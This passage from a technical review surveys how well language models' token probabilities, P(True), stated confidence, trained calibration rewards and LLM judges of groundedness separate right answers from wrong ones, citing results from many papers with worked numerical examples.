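In the paper's counts, removing the chat template, the special formatting around a conversation, eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for a Llama 8B model. These results don't support the paper's claim that most of the increase came from changes in the models' weights. Some of the template's effect may be dilution, since a model in a chat is more likely to answer in a full sentence that repeats the question, which would raise the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Even without the template, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals, so the weights still matter.

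Theory gives good reason to expect preference training to hurt calibration. Text prediction uses a loss that is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so the best probability for a word that comes next 30% of the time is 0.3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, instead rewards the model for widening the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and its objective does not favor stopping at the true frequency.

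*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B. The original and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as text prediction, were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied further supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3 models whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. For tasks that involved writing out a solution, the models were trained on their own correct solutions. After this fine-tuning, their scores had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879.

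A caller can't retrain a closed model but can rescale its scores against a set of labeled answers if those scores still rank answers well. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic similarly corrected one model's calibration by changing its temperature.

### After a chain of thought

A model may write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the final tokens may then only restate a conclusion already reached in the chain, with probabilities close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

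Reasoning that comes before an answer can distort the answer's token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) studied Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and reports that final-answer logprobs can be "heavily saturated" after long reasoning. For two datasets, the study therefore cut each reasoning chain at 95% of its length and asked for a one-token answer at that point. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an initial plan to check final-answer probabilities against correct labels, but reports that the probabilities were heavily biased once a chain contained a sentence such as "therefore the answer should be: C".

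In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested when a model's answer settles. They cut reasoning chains from three open models after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut and recorded its probability. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the probability usually jumped at a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% through a Gemma 4 model's chains. The models often rechecked the answer in later sentences, but its probability hardly changed.

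They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut the chain there, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left that part intact and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 50% of the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the jump and 72% for changes after it, so the later text has some influence.

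This is strong evidence that answers settle early, but weak evidence about wrong answers, because Scalena and colleagues kept only chains that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) provides better evidence on wrong answers. Confidence scores based on logprobs were above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and their calibration got worse as the reasoning progressed.

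The final answer's probabilities may still be useful. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sampled six solutions to each of 500 maths problems from Llama 3.1 8B. It computed the total logprobs of the reasoning and the final answer separately, and split the solutions at the median of each.

| | Low answer probability | High answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning probability | 31.6% right | 39.0% right |
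| High reasoning probability | 62.2% right | 71.7% right |

The probability of the reasoning mattered far more, but solutions with a high answer probability were right 7 to 10 percentage points more often. Llama 3.1 8B is not a reasoning model, though the paper reports the same pattern for reasoning models.

These findings are compatible because saturation affects calibration more than ranking. If every wrong answer scored 0.99 and every right one 0.9999, a threshold of 0.95 would accept all of them, yet the AUROC would be 1. In practice, the ranking gets worse too. On SimpleQA, the AUROC of the sequence probability is 0.81 for GPT-4o but 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model.

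### Scoring the reasoning itself

If the answer's tokens come too late, the obvious alternative is to score the chain that led to them. The best-known method is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It samples many chains for the same question and uses their token probabilities to decide which should count in a vote on the answer. For each token, it computes

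C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j log p_i,j

over the k most likely tokens at position i. The minus sign makes the score look like a measure of uncertainty, but a high value means confidence. When one token has almost all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7.

An average over a whole chain could hide a short stretch of bad reasoning, so DeepConf averages C over a sliding window, typically 2,048 tokens long. A chain's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the mean of C over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of chains and weights each one's vote by its score.

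Fu and colleagues compared this with a plain majority vote over 512 chains. The table shows accuracy on two maths competitions, where the score covers the last 2,048 tokens.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Top 90% of chains | Top 10% of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
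| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gain for DeepSeek 8B on HMMT is about four problems, and the gain for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME is less than one. In the last row, keeping only the most confident chains lowered accuracy, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model being overconfident on problems it gets wrong.

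DeepConf can also stop a chain as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote that always used 512 chains, with slightly higher accuracy. Not all of that reduction comes from the confidence score, because this version also stops sampling once the answers largely agree.

In later tests with 128 chains per question, however, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf's scores barely changed the result of the vote unless the method discarded 90% of the chains. The paper cautions that keeping only 10% of 128 chains leaves far fewer votes than in the original tests.

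Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, measured the average token confidence of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to programming problems. Right solutions had higher confidence overall, but on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong solutions averaged higher (9.03 against 8.79). Kong and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning that is confident from the start has skipped the search that a hard problem needs. They subtracted a multiple of the confidence near the start from the confidence at the end and picked the solution with the highest result. This raised accuracy from 65.7% for a single solution to 69.7%.

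How well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones also depends on the type of post-training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning had similar confidence in right and wrong reasoning chains at first, but the two quickly diverged, so filtering finished chains by confidence helped. For a Qwen model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, wrong chains could score higher than right ones, and filtering hurt.

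DeepConf's signal may simply reflect chain length, since wrong chains tend to be longer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, sampling 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Its AUROC compares right chains only with wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it.

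| Ranking of chains | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, the rest ranked chains no better than chance. The score depends on length partly because a longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly cancel this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly. In MATH500 chains of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest window confidence was on average 0.74 lower over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens to remove the drift, the difference was only 0.15.

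Using confidence to stop chains early did not help either. On MATH500, with half the full token budget, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best confidence-based stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods' accuracies were within 0.6 points of one another.

The audit doesn't refute Fu and colleagues' results. They used much larger models and harder problems, where length may be a weaker guide. Mallappa's AUROC on MATH500 was also computed from only 31 problems, because on each of the others the model's completed chains were all right or all wrong. And three-quarters of the completed GSM8K chains were shorter than one window, so DeepConf's score for them was the average over the whole chain. Still, anyone considering DeepConf should first check whether it beats picking the shortest chains, which requires no logprobs.

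## Can a model estimate the probability that its own answer is true?

A right answer can have a low sequence probability because the model splits its probability among many wordings. One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The model can reply with one token, even if the answer is worded unusually, and the probability it gives "True" is a confidence score called P(True).

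### How to compute P(True)

1. Put the question to the model and sample an answer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". End it with words such as "The proposed answer is:", so that the next token should be the label of an option.
3. Read the probabilities of the two labels at that position.
4. Divide the probability of the "True" label by the sum of the two:

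P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose a model has answered "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital. Given the second prompt, it assigns a probability of 0.27 to "A", 0.63 to "B" and 0.10 to all other tokens, so P(True) is 0.27 / 0.90, or 0.30. If the proposed answer is "Canberra" instead, the probabilities of "A" and "B" might be 0.81 and 0.09, which gives a P(True) of 0.90. The two scores add up to 1.2, even though at most one of the answers can be right, because the method computes each score from a separate prompt and doesn't require their sum to be 1 or less.

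The second call takes little compute because it generates only one token, but it requires logprobs. Without them, a caller can ask the second question several times and use the fraction of "True" replies as the score. Ten repetitions give a score in steps of 0.1.

### The original experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. The models answered trivia questions, filled in missing words in passages, did arithmetic, wrote out solutions to grade-school maths problems and wrote Python functions.

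The researchers first tested multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, both accuracy and calibration got much worse. The model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. A model can pick the best of several named options just by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" properly, it also has to judge whether the best one is good enough. A confidence score requires the same judgment.

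Asking about one option at a time worked better. When the prompt showed either the correct option or a random wrong one and asked whether it was true, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Judging their own answers was harder for the models. With a fixed prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, although the largest model's right answers still tended to score higher than its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot", but the prompt included six general worked examples, which the researchers wrote by hand and did not take from the task itself.

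Two changes to the prompt helped. Adding 20 examples from the same task improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on maths solutions and code. For the third president of the United States, for example, the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, then asked whether Monroe was correct. The list probably helps partly by showing how consistent the model's samples are; here, only Jefferson appears twice. Using both changes gave the best Brier score on every task.

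Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three different sets of questions. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. A caller can apply the same correction to P(True) using only the two label probabilities, and doing so leaves AUROC unchanged. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix, and current models go through far more reinforcement learning than the one they tested.

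### Predicting success before answering

The same paper introduced P(IK), short for "I know". P(True) rates a particular answer, while P(IK) is the model's estimate, made before it writes anything, of how likely it is to answer the question correctly. P(IK) requires training. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

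The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks in the table.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ranking carried over to new tasks to some degree, but calibration often did not. A model trained only on trivia gave P(IK) scores that were far too low on almost all the missing-word questions.

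P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) could mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text, trained both to produce P(IK), and compared their scores on questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 0.48 and 0.41. The score depends partly on the particular model, but these differences are small, and much of the score probably reflects general difficulty. A caller without access to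 the weights also can't train a model to produce P(IK).

### Asking the model to state a number

With text-only access, the simplest substitute for token probabilities is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for both an answer and the probability that it is right. This is often the only direct self-estimate available, because several leading APIs no longer return logprobs.

Early results were encouraging. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 model. The table shows ECE for ChatGPT on trivia, school science questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The researchers had no logprobs, so they estimated P(True) by sampling verdicts.

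| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

In the last row, ChatGPT listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the score is the probability of its top guess. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

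Most of the gain was in calibration. The researchers also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as a system discarded the least confident ones. On this measure, where 1 is best, stated confidence with one guess scored 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on SciQ, while agreement among answers scored 0.87 and 0.75. Stated confidence did better on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.55 against 0.42.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, with an average AUROC of only 0.63. In one test on grade-school maths, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but the score could not separate wrong answers from right ones because it was the same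 for all of them. For GPT-3.5 on the same dataset, replacing stated confidence with the agreement among five answers raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93.

### How well do newer models state their confidence?

The best recent models do much better than GPT-4 did. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times each and requested a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

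The last column of the table, calculated from the reported accuracies, gives the Brier score that a model with accuracy a would get if every answer had a confidence of a, such as 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6. This score is a × (1 − a). A model's actual Brier score has to be lower than this to show that its stated confidence carries useful information about individual answers.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
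|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

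ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time. But a random guesser is wrong three times in four and knows it, which makes the outcomes easier to predict than those of a model that is right 60% of the time. Compared with a constant score, only three models did no better: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite was much worse, and it was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date is no guarantee.

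GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121).

The mix of questions makes good scores easier to get. A model that states 25% for every unknowable question and 95% for every calculation will get a good Brier score without knowing which of its calculations are wrong. Developers usually need to separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same kind, and these results are weaker evidence that a model can do this.

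### Do the scores behave like probabilities?

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested one kind of question at a time. They mainly used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, which answered each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times. They scored the answers by stated confidence, by P(True) with no examples in the prompt, and by sampling consistency, measured as the share of the 16 answers with the same meaning. They measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root of the average.

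| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.559 | 0.778 |
| P(True) | 0.596 | 0.700 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.825 | 0.251 |

Both self-estimates were close to 1 for most answers, right or wrong, so they ranked the answers barely better than chance. Sampling consistency did far better, but this model is a favorable case. On 200-question subsets, the AUROC of sampling consistency ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 for six other models.

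The paper mainly aimed to test whether the scores are coherent, meaning that one consistent believer could hold them all as probabilities. Calibration can't establish coherence. In the 200-question tests, Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of exactly 0 for stated confidence, apparently because it stated 0 for every answer and got every answer wrong.

The simplest coherence test adds up the probabilities given to competing answers to the same question. At most one answer can be right, so the total can't exceed 1, and it must equal 1 if the answers cover all the possibilities. The total was off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). For example, if six different years each get a confidence of 1, the total is 6, which is off by 5. Sampling consistency always passes this test because the shares of the 16 answers add up to 1 by definition.

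Two other tests use two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the film's director?" The probability of getting the whole question right should equal the probability of naming the right director multiplied by the probability of then naming the right mother. Confidence in the answer to the whole question should also never be higher than confidence in the answer to the second step when the prompt supplies the director's name. The last two tests check that rewording a question or an answer leaves the score unchanged.

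Saturated scores, those stuck near 1, did well on these tests despite carrying almost no information, so a developer who relied only on the tests would choose them. If every score is 1.0, the product rule holds because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0, the whole question never scores higher than its second step, and rewording changes nothing. Stated confidence missed the product rule by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for sampling consistency. Sampling consistency also gave the whole question a higher score than its easier second step in 31% of cases, compared with a reported 4.9% for the saturated scores.

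Some of the 31% that Matta and colleagues interpret as incoherence in the model may instead come from factual errors. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to Anna having directed a film and has reliable information about Anna's mother. In fact Boris directed it, and the model has little information about his family. The model will have high confidence on "Who is the mother of the film's director?" and low confidence on "Who is Boris's mother?" These scores are consistent given its mistake about the director, but the test supplies the correct director and so counts them as a violation. With only 16 samples per question, chance will also put some pairs in the wrong order. The AUROC results don't depend on how the 31% is interpreted.

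### Why a model can approve its own mistakes

Self-checking catches only some errors. Sometimes a model assigns the right answer a higher probability, but random sampling produces a wrong one, such as "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. When the model then evaluates "Sydney" in a second prompt, the same knowledge that made "Canberra" more likely can lower P(True). But if the model has learned a falsehood, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it will probably repeat the error when it checks the answer.

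Suppose a model scores its own answers, and 40% of its wrong answers are slips that always score below its right answers. The other 60% are false beliefs that it can't distinguish from true ones. The scores rank the slips perfectly and the false beliefs no better than chance, so the AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If every error is a false belief, the AUROC is 0.5, however carefully the model checks its answers.

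A large model's mistakes tend to be hard for large models to recognize, including the model that made them. Kadavath and colleagues found evidence of this when they had models judge one another's answers. Smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the model judging them.

Presenting an answer as the model's own adds a separate upward bias to its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented each multiple-choice option either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, whether or not the model had chosen it. Across six open models, presenting an option as the model's own raised P(True) by 0.16 on average and a stated percentage by 18 points. When the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", which the researchers converted to numbers,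 the increase was 0.27. In GPT-5.2 the corresponding increases were 0.08, 11 points and 0.22.

The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total, depending on the method, was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. LLM judges also tend to favor their own output, which a later section covers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the answer in the user's message when asking for a confidence score. This adds no overhead and removes the bias that comes from the model appearing to have written the answer. Xiong and colleagues had tried something similar by asking for the confidence in a separate chat, which was the most consistently helpful of their prompting strategies for GPT-4. But the totals above 100% for answers from the user show that much of the overconfidence remains, and changing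 the framing cannot give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Where P(True) works

P(True) does much better on some tasks than it did on SimpleQA. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of detecting wrong or unsupported answers on 17 datasets, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers using reference answers. The table shows the paper's AUROC results, averaged over the four models.

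| Task | P(True) | Range across models | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59 |
| Question answering | 0.73 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.68 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.57 |
| Science problems | 0.66 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.56 |
| Summaries | 0.61 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.53 |
| RAG | 0.61 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.55 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.55 |

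P(True) was better than stated confidence on most tasks, with the largest difference in maths. Larger models can also do well in maths. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on OpenR1-Math. This fits the distinction between slips and false beliefs. A written solution contains the steps behind the answer, so a model that can apply the method can detect a faulty step when it rereads the solution. An answer to an obscure factual question contains no steps to check, so the model has to rely on the same memory that produced it.

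The weak RAG results give developers reason to be cautious about using P(True) to measure groundedness. Its AUROC was 0.73 for the larger Llama model but only 0.57 and 0.54 for the two Qwen models, which had the highest scores of the four on ordinary question answering. A model's good results on one task therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

The figures near 0.5 may be too high. None of the more than 500 figures in the paper's summary of results is below 0.5, although many are within a point or two of it. If some methods had no signal, about half of their figures should fall below 0.5 by chance. The benchmark may therefore reverse any confidence score that ranks wrong answers above right ones, which a developer could not do without labeled answers.

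### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to admit doubt. It typically pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. The reward is

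R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of this reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. A model can't exploit the reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because this avoids any penalty but earns 0.

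A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities when used alone, but it has no upper limit, so combining it with a reward for correctness can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that is right half the time and honestly states 0.5 would score −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it could get by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better on any question where the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

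Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table shows results on questions of this kind and the average over six other datasets. Rows use stated confidence unless described otherwise.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
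|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, average token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

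After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was no more informative than stating 100% every time, with an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On maths problems, a version of the method lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement in ranking was smaller. On the training task, the answer's average token probability was badly calibrated but ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR's advantage was clearest on the other datasets, where it had the highest AUROC of any method. Its ECE there was still 0.21, so a developer would need to recheck its calibration on each new task.

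According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the ADVICE paper (2025) attributes the remaining overconfidence partly to models stating a confidence without taking account of the answer they have just given. Such a confidence would be closer to P(IK) than to P(True), since it would rate the question and ignore the answer. ORCE (2026) trains the answer and the confidence separately and tries to make the confidences rank the answers in order of correctness. All these methods change the model's weights, so someone who uses a closed model through an API depends on the provider to apply them.

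## How does an LLM judge score groundedness, and how often is it wrong?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an output against a criterion. Checking groundedness requires only the answer and the source, so a judge can in principle check answers on subjects its training didn't cover. A model that checks an answer without the source relies on its training and can approve a false claim that it learned there. Developers can have a judge grade single claims, sentences or whole answers, and the choice affects both the score and the errors the judge makes.

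### Counting supported claims

In the usual procedure, a judge splits the answer into short claims, checks each one against the source, and reports the share that the source supports. Min and colleagues used an early version in 2023 in FActScore, which scores biographies written by language models. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, built a similar procedure for RAG and released it as a software library. They call the score faithfulness and compute it in three steps:

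1. Give a model the question and the answer, and ask it to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer.
2. Give the model the retrieved text and the list of statements. For each statement, it writes a brief explanation and then answers Yes or No to whether the text supports it.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the total:

F = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of statements and V is the set that got a Yes.

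Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days. Return postage is free. We refund the card used for the purchase." The shop's chatbot tells a customer: "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days. Postage is free. The refund goes to the card you paid with and arrives within five days." The reply makes four claims, about the deadline, the postage, the card and the arrival time. The policy supports all but the last, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

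If the model merges the three supported claims into one statement in the first step, there are only two statements, and the score falls to 0.5 even though the answer is the same. Other ways of splitting the answer give other scores.

| How the model splits the answer | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Unworn" and "within 30 days" become separate claims | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Four claims, as above | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
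| One claim per sentence | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| The three supported claims merged into one | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| The whole answer as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, this answer would pass under two of these splits and fail under three. Scores from two systems are comparable only if the same model split both sets of answers with the same prompt. A score of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75% probability that the answer is grounded, since any careful reader of the policy would see that it isn't fully grounded.

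The formula also gives every claim the same weight. If the chatbot added six more sentences copied from the policy, the score would rise to 9/10, but the customer would still expect a refund within five days. For a shop that has to keep its promises, the number of unsupported claims is more useful than the share of supported ones.

Es and colleagues tested their claim-based score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without it, and two annotators chose the more faithful answer of each pair. The score picked the same answer as the annotators in 95% of cases. When ChatGPT instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, the higher rating matched the annotators' choice in 72% of cases. When the researchers asked it to pick the better answer directly, it matched in 54%, barely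 above the 50% expected from guessing.

Splitting the answer clearly helped the GPT-3.5 judge. But the pairs were easy to judge because the events happened after the model's training data ended, so an answer written without the page was mostly guesswork. A judge in a deployed system has the harder task of finding one unsupported claim in an answer that is otherwise fine.

### Small models trained to check sentences

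Checking claims one by one takes many model calls. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) notes that FActScore's biographies contain 26 to 41 claims each, though they are only 110 to 150 words long. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Ragas uses fewer calls by putting all the statements in one prompt, but a large model still has to read the source for every answer.

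Tang and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to do the checking instead. It takes a document and a sentence and returns a score. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. Finding training examples was the hard part, because one sentence can contain several facts and the support for one fact can be spread across a document.

They had GPT-4 write such cases. They split a claim written by a person into facts and asked for two sentences per fact that support it only in combination. For the claim that a town's library is older than its museum, one sentence could date the library to 1950 and the other the museum to 1970. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and other versions that each left one out. Without the museum's date, the document no longer supports the claim, though it still discusses both buildings.

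The researchers combined 14,000 synthetic examples, from this and a related method, with 21,000 from an existing dataset. They tested the model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they had assembled from ten datasets in which people labeled whether a document supports a claim. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost and beat earlier specialized checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points. It did this without first splitting sentences into claims, which removes the arbitrary step in the shoe example. Prices have changed since the cost comparison was made in 2024, but a developer can still run a model of this size on an ordinary machine.

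The design has two weaknesses. The model scores each sentence without the ones around it, so it can't resolve the "it" in "It arrives within five days" unless another step rewrites the sentence first. When there are several documents, the method uses the highest score among them, so a sentence counts as supported even if one document supports it and another contradicts it.

### FACTS Grounding and whole-answer verdicts

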